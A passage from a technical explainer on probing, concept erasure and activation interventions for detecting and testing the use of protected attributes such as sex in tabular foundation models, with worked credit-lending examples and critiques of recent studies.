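2. run the other 4,000 borrowers through the network as query rows and save their representations at every layer;
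3. train a probe for each layer on 3,000 of the query rows, using the borrowers' known sex;
4. measure each probe's AUC on the remaining 1,000;
5. train classifiers on the original columns for the same 3,000 borrowers and test them on the same 1,000;
6. shuffle the sex labels and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, to see what AUC chance alone produces.

The simplest probe is linear. For a representation $h$, it estimates

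$$P(\text{woman}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

The probe should use query rows because the network receives the outcomes of the context rows. If women in the table default less often than men, a probe could use a context row's outcome to help predict the borrower's sex. It can't do this with a query row, whose outcome the network never receives.

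Testing on held-out borrowers matters more here than in most prediction problems, because a linear probe with 512 inputs (the size of a row representation in TabPFN-3) and only 400 training examples can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. All of a borrower's loans also have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe can match a borrower's test loan to their training loan and predict the same sex. Shuffling the labels loan by loan would not reveal this mistake, because loans from the same borrower would no longer reliably share a label.

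The shuffled labels show how large an AUC has to be before it means anything. If the scores have no relation to group, the AUC on a single held-out sample has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1n_2}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups. With 500 women and 500 men in the test, an AUC above 0.53 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 50 of each, it has to exceed about 0.60.

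Reusing the same people's data makes false alarms more common. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, a study of language models, Hai and Li (2026) ran their procedure on noise. When they split one sample in five different ways and treated the results as independent, the test gave a false alarm 22 to 32 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Running many tests adds to the problem. Even a less flawed version of the test produced at least one false alarm in 83 to 95 percent of sets of 24 tests on noise. Scanning 24 layers of one network is less risky than running 24 separate tests because neighbouring layers give similar results. The auditor should still choose the layer using the training borrowers and test it once on the others.

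### The raw-input baseline

Once the context rows are fixed, a query row's representation is a function of that row's own entries. Processing data can remove information but cannot add any, a result known as the data-processing inequality. For entries $x$, a representation $h(x)$ and a group $S$,

$$I(h(x);S)\le I(x;S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied this inequality to probes of language models.

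In the Northside example, postcode is the only column related to group, and the best possible guess from it has an AUC of 0.80, so no representation of those customers can do better. If a probe scored 0.88 on a large test sample, the auditor should look for a mistake, such as a customer who appears in both the training and test sets.

A probe therefore cannot find a proxy that is absent from the columns. An auditor who wants to know only whether the table reveals sex can train a good classifier on the table itself, as Weerts and colleagues suggest, without access to the network. Comparing the probe's score with that classifier's shows how much of the group information remains readable in the hidden representations. If the classifier reaches an AUC of 0.80 on the columns and the probe reaches 0.55 on the last layer, the network has discarded most of the group information or stored it in a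 form the probe cannot read.

The inequality concerns information, not how easily a classifier can extract it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) shows that no such inequality holds for a learner with limited data, so a probe may well do better on representations than on the original columns. This could happen with Sharma's "local pocket" of group members in the middle of a feature's range. Ranking people by the raw value barely detects the group. If a network's layers converted that value into its distance from the middle, even a linear probe could detect the group, although the representation would contain no new information.

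The auditor needs two classifiers trained on the original columns. One should be the same type as the probe, to show whether the network made group membership easier to predict. The other should be as strong as possible, to estimate how much group information the columns already contained. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes a more direct comparison between a probe given both the baseline (here, the original columns) and the representation, and a probe given only the baseline. The difference in their performance measures how much group information the representation makes usable beyond the baseline.

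The same reasoning applies across layers. If the probe receives all of a row's activations, a rise in AUC between layers 3 and 8 means that group membership has become easier to read. If it receives only one of the row's tokens, attention may also have moved information about group membership into that token from the others.

Models that process text need a stronger baseline. A woman's first name that occurs only once in the table is useless to a classifier that has never encountered it, but the language model inside TILE or ConTextTab may place it close to other women's names. The name already carries information about sex, but using it requires outside knowledge. A fair baseline should therefore include a separate classifier that predicts sex from names.

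### FairTFM and its probe test

The closest thing to a published probe for protected attributes in a tabular foundation model is part of the August 2026 FairTFM study by Kenfack and colleagues. If $L_y$ is the error of FairTFM's outcome prediction and $L_s$ the error of its second output, which predicts the protected attribute from the same shared layers, training pursues two goals:

$$\text{attribute output: minimise } L_s,\qquad \text{shared layers: minimise } L_y-\lambda L_s.$$

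The attribute output learns to detect whatever group information is present. Gradient reversal multiplies that output's training signal by −1 before it reaches the shared layers, so these layers change in the direction that makes the attribute harder to predict. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of this goal relative to accuracy.

During training, the column that served as the attribute entered the network as a separate token in every context row. If the column was numeric, the team first divided its values into groups of random sizes. Query rows had a placeholder instead, so the network did not receive the attribute of the person it was predicting for.

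Kenfack and colleagues tested the result on 132 tasks, the 120 census tasks described earlier and 12 from other standard fairness datasets. The averages for the census tasks, with gaps in percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC for the outcome | Parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0 | 0.801 | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Boosted trees | 74.4 | 0.760 | 11.6 | 9.7 |
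| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9 | 0.754 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1 | 0.743 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8 | 0.731 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

The paper summarizes this as a 32–75 percent improvement in fairness over the strongest tabular foundation model, with a 2–11 percent loss in accuracy. Both ranges are relative changes. The 2 percent figure is wrong for that comparison because it comes from the comparison with boosted trees. FairTFM's accuracy is at least 5.3 percent lower than that of TabPFN-2.5.

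TabPFN-2.5 is a much larger model than FairTFM, so part of the accuracy loss has nothing to do with fairness. FairTFM has six layers, and its training tables had only 150 rows and six features each. The team also trained nanoTabPFN, an ordinary model of the same size, on the same kind of data. On ten tasks, FairTFM at $\lambda=0.7$ had about the same accuracy as nanoTabPFN and smaller fairness gaps. This is the best evidence that the adversarial training itself improves fairness, and that a moderate amount of it reduces accuracy only slightly.

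The improvements were even larger on the 12 additional tasks, where the parity difference was 1.1 points at $\lambda=25$. For every version of FairTFM, the equalized odds and equal opportunity differences are identical to three decimals. This can happen only if the gap among people with a positive outcome was the larger of the two error gaps in practically every task and run. No other model in the comparison shows this pattern, so the figures need checking.

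Kenfack and colleagues also compared FairTFM with boosted trees trained under explicit fairness constraints. They report that FairTFM at $\lambda=0.7$ had an equal opportunity difference 20 percent smaller than that of trees constrained on the same measure. But trees constrained on demographic parity had a slightly smaller equal opportunity difference than FairTFM (5.4 points compared with 5.6) and were more accurate (77.8 percent compared with 75.2). FairTFM's main advantage is that one trained network handles any table and any protected attribute, while the trees need new training for each.

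For the probe test, the team used a single prediction task, income in Alabama, with sex, race and age in turn as the protected attribute. They trained classifiers to predict the attribute from three sources:

- the original columns, with an average AUC of 0.783;
- the final representations of nanoTabPFN, with an average AUC of 0.746;
- the final representations of FairTFM at $\lambda=25$, with an average AUC of 0.542.

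The ordinary model thus retained most of the group information present in the columns, although it was not trained to predict group. The strongest adversarial training removed most of the group information that the probe could detect. The numbers also fall in the order expected from the data-processing inequality.

The experiment is small, though, with each average covering only three attributes and three random seeds. The standard deviation for nanoTabPFN was 0.10, almost three times the gap between its average and the average for the original columns. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between attributes, so comparing the representations with the original columns attribute by attribute would be more informative. Each test also covered at most about 480 people, because the census tables have at most about 12,000 rows, a fifth of those served as query rows, and a fifth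 of the query rows tested the probe. Chance alone moves the AUC of a test that size by about 0.03. The paper describes this split only for the representations. If the classifier on the original columns had more people to train on, that would explain part of its lead.

The paper calls its probe linear, but the classifier was XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. FairTFM's low AUC is more impressive in one way, because trees can find patterns that a linear probe misses. But trees split on one number at a time and can do badly when a signal is spread thinly across all 192 numbers of a representation. A linear probe might do better there, so the result doesn't completely rule out linear or nonlinear leaks.

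Kenfack and colleagues conclude that FairTFM removes group information and leaves the rest, because the AUC for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805. But that drop was measured at $\lambda=0.7$, while the 0.542 for the protected attribute comes from a different model, trained with $\lambda=25$.

Removing all group information may be incompatible with good predictions. In the loan example with 200 applicants, 26 percent of members and 14 percent of non-members would default. A representation that predicted default perfectly and contained nothing else would still predict group membership with an AUC of 0.56. The higher the AUC for the outcome, the more of this group information must remain.

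### When a probe finds nothing

An AUC near 0.5 can mean that the group information is gone or that the probe can't detect it. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 for both women and men. The two numbers always have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. Neither number alone indicates a person's sex, and a linear probe that receives both does no better than guessing, but a probe that multiplies them identifies everyone's sex because the product is +1 for women and −1 for men.

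Adversarial training can hide a protected attribute without removing it, because it trains the network against one particular adversary. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict the writer's demographic group. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance by the end of training, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations recovered the attributes with substantially higher accuracy across several tasks and datasets. They advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

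FairTFM passes a somewhat stricter test, since its probe was a new classifier of a different type from the adversary. An ordinary audit of the outputs can also detect group information, without a probe. FairTFM computes its predictions from the same representation that the attribute output uses. If that representation were independent of group, the predictions would be too, and any parity difference would be sampling noise. On the census tasks, the parity difference at $\lambda=25$ still averaged 5.9 points. That is probably too large to be noise alone, so in at least some of the tasks the representation probably kept some group information, which a weak probe could miss.

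Mathematical methods for erasing a concept have similar limits. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that the methods with proofs protect only against linear probes, while stronger methods come with few guarantees. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that existing methods remained vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers.

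Simai and colleagues prove that complete erasure is possible in an ideal case. They compress each representation into a code and train a decoder to rebuild the original from the code and the person's group. If the code is independent of group and the rebuilding is perfect, the code contains everything in the representation except group. The proof assumes that everything else about a person is unrelated to group. This assumption fails in a loan table, where weekly hours are related to sex and may also be relevant to repayment. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the ideal, so the team still had to check its results with nonlinear probes.

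Researchers now often run several probes. *FairSplit* (2026), which splits embeddings into one part meant to hold group information and another meant to be free of it, used a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, averaging each probe's results over five seeds. On features from a frozen image model, the linear probe predicted group membership from the part meant to be free of group information with 50 to 64 percent balanced accuracy, where 50 percent is chance. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which probed language-model representations for patients' recorded race, also added a nonlinear probe and warns that results depend on the probe's capacity and on which representation it receives.

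Several failed probes are better evidence than one, but they still support only a limited claim. An auditor can report that specific probes, trained on data from a given number of people, had an AUC no higher than a stated bound. A lender would need more evidence to claim that its model is "blind to sex".

### Group information in a few rows

Hai and Li's theory of probe failure starts from the observation that how well a linear probe appears to work on a language model depends on the test sentences. The probe easily separates mentions of men from mentions of women when every sentence contains one or the other, but the same probe on the same model can look weak when most sentences contain neither.

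They call the share of inputs that carry a group marker $\alpha$. The representations of marked inputs form two clusters, one per group, whose centres lie $s$ standard deviations apart. Unmarked inputs lie halfway between and reveal nothing. The highest AUC that any linear probe can reach is then

$$\text{AUC}_{\max}=\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

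where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUC compares random pairs of people from different groups, and the three terms cover the pairs in which both people are marked, one is, or neither is. When the clusters are far apart, only the last kind of pair comes down to a coin toss, and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{AUC}_{\max}\approx\frac12+\frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)}{2}.$$

Hai and Li tested this on six language models and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a marker of the attribute, the probes had an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When 30 percent of 300 sentences contained a marker, the probes reached 0.67 to 0.73, and the formula gives a maximum of about 0.755. The models were the same in both tests, so the drop came from the smaller share of sentences with markers.

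Nobody seems to have tested this theory on tabular foundation models, but tables contain the same kind of pattern. Suppose a column for parental-leave payments reveals the sex of 5 percent of women and 5 percent of men with certainty, and nothing else in the table is related to sex. The best possible AUC is then 0.549, which an auditor might dismiss as close to chance even though the representation reveals the sex of one borrower in twenty. Averages hide rare proxies in probe results, as they do in Sharma's tests of single features. An auditor can look for such cases by checking the borrowers for whom the probe's predictions are most confident.

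Small samples can hide them altogether. When the clusters are far apart, the smallest share of marked inputs that a test on $n$ people can detect is roughly

$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{3n}},$$

even with the best possible probe and an even chance of success. With 300 people, this is 5.5 percent. To detect a marker that 1 percent of people carry, the auditor would need about 9,000. Probes that have to learn from data need more still. In Hai and Li's simulations, the share had to be 2 to 2.5 times as large as the formula suggests. They argue that an auditor who finds nothing below this limit should call the audit "underpowered", not the model unbiased.

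Linear probes can also fail because of the shape of the representations. If the two groups lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere, they can be far apart along the surface but close in a straight line. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance, which can't exceed the sphere's diameter. A nonlinear probe could in principle follow the surface, but in the simulations random noise in all directions blurred people's positions on it, and nonlinear probes recovered almost none of the difference.

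On Hai and Li's language models, nonlinear probes did slightly worse than linear ones. Across 72 settings with 300 sentences each, a small neural network's AUC was typically 0.015 lower than the linear probe's, and it detected the attribute in 53 settings, compared with 69. In the work on erasure, nonlinear probes find what linear ones miss, probably because erasure and adversarial training remove the patterns that are easiest to find, whereas nobody had tried to hide anything in Hai and Li's models. An auditor with a few hundred labelled people may do best with a linear probe on an ordinary model, but should add nonlinear ones for a model such as FairTFM.

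In the two language models where Hai and Li scanned every layer, the last layer was never the best one when only some sentences had markers, and choosing a better layer raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. Kenfack and colleagues probed only the final representations of nanoTabPFN, so probing an earlier layer might give a higher score than their 0.746.

In the experiment closest to the problem of proxies, Hai and Li trained a probe only on sentences with explicit gender markers, then applied it to sentences that mentioned an occupation but no gender. The probe separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model. These models therefore represent job titles partly along the same direction as gender. The same could be true of the language models that some tabular systems use to process job titles, so the text vectors are worth probing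 separately.

### Probes and changing context rows

A probe for sex might be more useful if an auditor could train it once and apply it to every table. The available evidence suggests that this will not work. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, a study from January, gave TabPFN v2 small synthetic tables in which the outcome followed the formula

$$z=\alpha x+\beta y,$$

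with different coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in each table. They then trained probes to read the coefficients from the activations.

In one experiment, every table was a separate context. The probe did badly even on its own training data, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN encodes the same coefficient differently for each context. In another experiment, they combined all the tables into a single context and added a column indicating each row's pair of coefficients. Probes recovered the coefficients well from held-out rows, and their performance improved sharply at layer 6 and declined at the last layer.

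The probe's success within one context is limited evidence because the added column identified the coefficient pair, so the probe could succeed by recognising the pair and looking up its coefficients. Gupta and colleagues think this is the likely explanation. They left out the column's own token, but attention had already spread its information to the other tokens.

The failure across contexts is also hard to interpret. For that experiment, the team joined the activations of all rows in a table into one long vector, so each table supplied only one training example. In the successful experiment, each row was an example. A linear probe with more inputs than examples can normally fit its training data exactly, so a poor training score may partly reflect a problem with how the probe was fitted. A cleaner test would run the same people as query rows under two contexts, then train the probe on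 activations from one context and test it on activations from the other.

Still, there are good reasons to expect the same outcome for protected attributes. TabPFN has no built-in concept of sex, so nothing in its pretraining would give sex a fixed place in the activations. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) met a related difficulty in TabPFN-2.5, which they report in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a later study with one author in common. They computed a direction in the activations from some rows and tried to use it to steer predictions for others, with almost no effect. They attribute this to the model's dependence on context, but describe the finding as preliminary.

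A lender should therefore retrain its probes whenever it refreshes the context rows. It may need a separate probe for each of TabPFN-3's eight differently prepared copies of the table. If it pools representations from several contexts, it should also adjust the baseline. For example, if the lender uses one context for Northside and another for Southside, the representations may reveal which context produced them, and so something about group, even if the applicants' rows contain no postcode. The baseline classifier on the original columns would then need an input identifying the context used for each person.

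Another result affects which token to probe. In tables where $z=ab+c$, Gupta and colleagues found that the token for the missing outcome contained the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ by layer 5. If the same happens with loans, the outcome token contains a borrower's weekly hours and postcode well before the last layer. A probe that detects sex there may only be detecting copies of the input columns. All of these experiments used simple arithmetic without noise, so the layer numbers may not carry over to real tables.

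### Single neurons

A probe combines all the numbers in a representation. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked instead for individual neurons in TabPFN v2 that respond to a single concept. They counted each of the 192 numbers in a representation at each of 12 layers as a neuron, for a total of 2,304. The concepts were the diagnosis codes of emergency-department patients, and the model predicted death in hospital, transfer to intensive care, either of those two outcomes, or admission to hospital.

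For every neuron $i$ and concept $j$, they calculated the mutual information between the neuron's activation and the diagnosis. They let $p_{ij}$ be the share of neurons with at least as much mutual information for that concept, and defined

$$\text{surprisal}_{ij}=-\log p_{ij},\qquad \text{selectivity}_{ij}=\frac{\text{surprisal}_{ij}}{\sum_c \text{surprisal}_{ic}}.$$

Selectivity is 1 if a neuron stands out for only one concept, and lower if it stands out for several. For each of the four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the pair of neuron and concept with the best combination of the two measures. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron in the last layer and the code for congenital malformations. A neuron in layer 8 had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. Only these two of the four results were statistically significant.

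Surprisal measures how a neuron's mutual information with a diagnosis ranks against that of the other neurons, so the top neuron always gets the maximum surprisal of 7.74, even if the relationship is very weak. The neuron for congenital malformations had a surprisal of 6.13, which means it ranked only fifth of the 2,304 neurons for that diagnosis. The significance test also assumes that neurons are independent, but neurons in the same network are not.

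*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) presents a later tool that fixes both problems. The tool uses mutual information directly and excludes rare diagnoses. It estimates chance levels by shuffling whole sets of diagnoses among patients, which preserves the correlations between conditions. In a newer, 24-layer TabPFN, fewer than 1 percent of neurons responded significantly and selectively to any diagnosis. The best pairs involved cancer, obesity, depression and heart disease, among others, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. Although the model had changed as well as the method, this difference is a reason not to read much into the earlier examples.

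Neither study tested a protected attribute. Knauer and colleagues mention searching for bias-related neurons only as future work, although their 64 input features include demographics. The analysis would be easy to repeat with sex or age in place of a diagnosis, but the result would depend on which other concepts were included, because selectivity is a share of the total across all of them. If sex were the only concept, every neuron with any relationship to it would have a selectivity of 1. And if the network spreads information about sex over many neurons, each weakly related to it, a search for single neurons could find nothing even though an ordinary probe recovered sex easily.

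## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

Suppose two credit models represent each applicant by the same two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$. On average, $h_1$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, while $h_2$ is unrelated to sex. The first model's score is $2h_1+h_2$, and the second's is $h_2$.

A probe for sex gives the same result on both models because it receives the same numbers. If $h_1$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the best possible AUC is 0.76. Suppose an auditor sets $h_1$ to 0.5 for everyone. The gap between women's and men's average scores falls from 2 points to zero in the first model, but no score changes in the second, so only the first model uses the information about sex that both encode.

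A real network has hundreds of coordinates and no formula an auditor can read. To find out whether it uses group information, the auditor has to change the activations and run the rest of the network.

### Ways to change activations

Ablation replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with zero or with its average over many rows. The component's effect is the difference between the normal prediction and the prediction after the replacement. The average is usually safer, because later layers may never receive a zero in normal use.

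Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Take borrower F, who works 24 hours a week and has a predicted default risk of 30 percent. Suppose the prediction falls to 20 percent when the auditor changes her hours to 40. The auditor then runs the 24-hour row again, but overwrites the activations at one site with those from the 40-hour run. The usual measure is the share of the difference that this restores:

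$$\text{restoration}=\frac{\hat y_{\text{patched}}-\hat y_{24}}{\hat y_{40}-\hat y_{24}}.$$

If the patched prediction is 22 percent, restoration is (22 − 30)/(20 − 30) = 0.8, so most of the effect of hours passes through that site.

This kind of patching follows a column. If the table has no column for sex, the auditor has to locate sex in the activations by comparing women with men. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe with weights $w$ and removes the direction it found:

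$$h\leftarrow h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

It then trains a new probe on the result and repeats both steps until the probes do no better than chance. Each round removes one dimension, so many rounds may also remove a lot of information unrelated to sex.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean representations of women and men, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. LEACE replaces $h$ with

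$$r(h)=h-s(h)\,\delta,\qquad s(h)=\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The number $s(h)$ measures how far a borrower's representation lies toward the women's side. After erasure, both groups have the same mean. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear probe fitted to the erased data can then do no better than a constant guess. Among linear methods, LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the representations. In the two-coordinate example, it would set $h_1$ to its overall average and leave $h_2$ unchanged.

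Amnesic probing turns erasure into a test of use. The auditor erases sex at one layer, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the predictions with the original ones. Steering adds group information instead of removing it:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\,\delta.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this moves a man's representation by the average difference between women and men.

Linear erasure can miss group information that a model uses. In the earlier example of two numbers whose signs match for women and differ for men, each number has the same mean in both groups, so LEACE removes nothing. Even if the model's score were the product of the two numbers, and so depended only on sex, LEACE would not change any prediction.

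### A test for a credit table

Take the lender from the probing example again, with 4,000 past borrowers of known sex as query rows. An auditor could

1. fix the context rows and the random seed, and save the query rows' representations at one layer;
2. estimate $\delta$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from 2,000 of the borrowers;
3. rerun another 1,000 with sex erased at that layer, and record every new score and decision;
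4. train new probes, linear and nonlinear, on the erased representations of the last 1,000, and test them on the borrowers from step 3;
5. repeat step 3 with 999 random directions in place of $\delta$;
6. repeat the whole test with new context rows.

The auditor should report the average absolute change in score, since increases for some borrowers can cancel decreases for others in a signed average. The auditor should also report the share of decisions that change and the change in the gap between women and men. The score is needed alongside the decisions because a small change in score alters decisions only for people near the cutoff.

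Step 5 is needed because disturbing the activations in any way may change predictions. For a fair comparison, the auditor keeps $s(h)$ for each borrower and replaces $\delta$ with a random vector of the same length. If $k$ of the 999 random directions change the scores at least as much as erasing sex does, the p-value is $(k+1)/1000$. Random vectors are a fairly weak control because many of them point in directions along which real borrowers hardly differ. For a stricter control, the auditor could repeatedly split the borrowers into two random groups and replace the random vector with the difference between the groups' means, rescaled to the length of $\delta$.

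Where to erase depends on the network's design. In TabPFN v2, the auditor has to erase sex from every token in the query row, because attention can copy it back from any token that still contains it. Erasure is simpler in TabPFN-3, whose final stage represents each row as a single vector, but each of the model's eight passes may need its own $\delta$. In both models, the auditor should leave the context rows unchanged at first, because changing them would also change what the model learns from past loans.

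Step 6 is needed for the same reason that probes need retraining, and because new context rows can change how the later layers use the direction that separates women from men. Applying the old $\delta$ under the new context as an extra test would show whether the lender can reuse an eraser or has to fit a new one with every refresh.

### When group and risk share a direction

Suppose the test finds a large effect. The erased direction may also contain information about risk that the lender is entitled to use.

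For example, suppose the model represents postcode as a coordinate that is 1 for Northside and 0 for Southside. The coordinate averages 0.8 for group members and 0.2 for everyone else, so LEACE sets it to 0.5 for all customers. The predicted risk becomes 0.13 + 0.20 × debt, and the 2.2-point gap between the groups disappears. At a cutoff of 20 percent, Northside customers with debt between 26 and 35 percent of income now get loans, and Southside customers with debt between 35 and 44 percent no longer do.

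If postcode predicted default only because it predicted group, the scores after erasure are those that discrimination-free pricing would give. The test gives the same result in the factory version, but there erasure removes a real difference in risk. The experiment shows that scores depend on the postcode coordinate, but not why that coordinate is useful.

He and colleagues prove a more general version of this problem. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the groups' default rates, and suppose a linear score is on average $d$ points higher for people who default than for people who repay, in both groups. If erasure gives the two groups the same average score, then among people with the same outcome the averages must differ by

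$$m_{\text{members}}-m_{\text{others}}=-\beta d.$$

In the earlier example of 200 applicants, 26 percent of members and 14 percent of non-members would default, so $\beta$ is 0.12. If $d$ is 10 points, members who would repay score 1.2 points lower after the erasure than non-members who would repay, even though the original score may have treated them alike. The erasure itself therefore causes some of the changes that the auditor measures.

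The same study proposes a variant called TC-LEACE, which removes the difference between group means among people with the same outcome. The groups' overall means can still differ to the extent that their default rates do. This is a better eraser for a lender that has outcomes for its past loans, but it doesn't solve the factory problem. Most Northside customers who repaid are group members, so TC-LEACE would erase postcode too.

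### Interventions on tabular foundation models

In June 2026, Gupta and colleagues published patching, ablation and steering experiments on TabPFN-2.5. They used the version for numeric targets, which has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention between columns. The target was $y=ab+c$ in one task, which had three features, and the square of the sum of 50 features in the other.

Their first experiment changed some inputs and then restored the complete activations after one layer. This recovered about 100 percent of the original prediction at every layer. They describe the result as consistent with information being spread widely through the network, but it would occur in any network of this kind. Everything the later layers receive is in $H_\ell$, the full set of activations after layer $\ell$. If $g_\ell$ stands for the rest of the network, then

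$$\hat y_{\text{patched}}=g_\ell(H_\ell^{\text{clean}})=\hat y_{\text{clean}}.$$

Restoring a whole layer is a good way to check that the code works, but it reveals almost nothing about where a computation happens, because a model that did the whole computation in a single neuron would also score 100 percent.

Narrower patches were more informative. When the team altered only feature $b$, restoring the token for $b$ in the first five layers recovered the prediction. By the last layer, restoring the token for the missing outcome recovered nearly all of the prediction, so the influence of $b$ had moved to that token. In a loan table, an auditor might therefore intervene on the token for weekly hours early in the network and on the outcome token later.

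On the task with 50 features, restoring any single token recovered almost nothing. A proxy made up of many weakly informative columns could produce the same result, because no single token would matter even if their combined effect were large. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that patching one site at a time cannot detect some interactions between sites. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, patching both sites together made the target interaction more than ten times as visible.

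Ablating single heads had small effects. The largest was 0.076 standard deviations on the first task and 0.074 on the second, both from the same head. The other two heads peaked at about 0.016 on the first task and 0.035 on the second. The most influential head had its largest effect in the first layer on the first task and in layer 16 on the second, which Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute to the tasks' different complexity. But on the second task, this head's effect in the first layer was 0.066, nearly as large as its peak, so the evidence for a shift is weak.

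Components can matter together even when removing any one of them has little effect. Biloš and colleagues removed the layers of TabICLv2's final stage one at a time, and no removal lowered accuracy by more than 3 points. Making attention uniform in all twelve layers lowered it by 29 points. If several layers can each pass on information about sex, ablating them one by one could miss the model's use of it.

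Biloš and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates encoding from use. In TabICLv2, they zeroed the last part of the network that condenses each table row into a vector. The model's accuracy fell by 28 points, but a new probe trained on the altered vectors still predicted the outcome with 75.2 percent accuracy, down from 81.2 percent. So most of the information was still present, but in a form that the later layers could no longer use.

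In the steering experiment mentioned earlier, Gupta and colleagues computed a direction by averaging the difference between the activations for rows with the product $ab$ and for the same rows with $b$ set to zero. They used 512 rows to calculate the direction, 256 others to choose its strength and a further 256 to test it. Steering along it improved the prediction error by 0.0 percent, and random directions did no better. Estimates of the direction from two separate sets of rows had a cosine similarity of 0.71, so it was not merely noise.

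They attribute the failure to TabPFN lacking the kind of stable task vector that some attention heads in language models produce, which researchers can extract and reuse. That may be right, but steering was also hard here because the product $ab$ is positive for some rows, negative for others, and averages zero, so adding the same vector to every row was unlikely to reproduce it. A group difference that shifts all members' scores in the same direction might be easier to steer.

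Editing attention is another way to steer a frozen tabular model. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, changed the attention scores $S$ in TabPFN v2 before the network converted them into shares:

$$\text{attention}=\text{softmax}(S+\gamma M).$$

The matrix $M$ marks which columns the outcome token should attend to more, based on a causal diagram, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Steering attention this way raised AUC by 0.011 on synthetic tables whose query rows came from a changed population, while using a random diagram produced no gain. On real hospital data, steering the full set of features at a fixed strength raised R² for length of stay by 0.029 in one group of patients and lowered it by 0.020 in another.

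These gains are small, but they show that an intervention on attention can have a specific effect on new rows, even though it adds no single direction to the activations. An auditor could try the intervention with a negative value for postcode. A null result would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use postcode, because other tokens may already have copied that information by then.

No one appears to have published a study that intervenes on a protected attribute in the activations of a tabular foundation model. FairTFM comes closest, but Kenfack and colleagues suppressed the attribute during pretraining, so comparing FairTFM with an ordinary model means comparing two differently trained networks rather than one network with and without group information. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) includes a test for gender bias on German credit data, but it converts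 the table to text and steers a language model. Evidence on protected attributes, or anything like them, therefore has to come from other kinds of model.

### Chest X-ray models

Researchers can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and from the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease. In a 2023 study, Glocker and colleagues retrained the last layer of such networks to predict patients' characteristics. They concluded that success on this test cannot show whether a diagnosis depends on those characteristics. Retraining the last layer is a probe, and it would succeed on both models in the opening example.

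He and colleagues measured the effect of intervening on X-ray representations, using 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, a treatment for a collapsed lung. This poses the same statistical problem as a protected attribute, since 88 percent of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with only 11 percent of those without.

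Erasing tube information with LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. An auditor who attributed the whole drop to reliance on tubes would overestimate that reliance. The classifier's scores identified tubes better than even a perfect diagnosis would have, so it did rely on them to some extent. But erasure also lowered the AUC from 0.886 to 0.808 among images without tubes, where looking for a tube could not have helped. At least that part of the loss came from removing legitimate medical information. TC-LEACE kept the AUC at 0.865 overall and 0.854 among images without tubes.

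The erasure was also incomplete. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the method guarantees. On new images, however, probes that also received the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. The AUC of a nonlinear classifier for collapsed lungs fell by only 0.021. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes was wider in tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. After erasure, linear probes had an AUC of about 0.55 on new photographs, while nonlinear probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.90.

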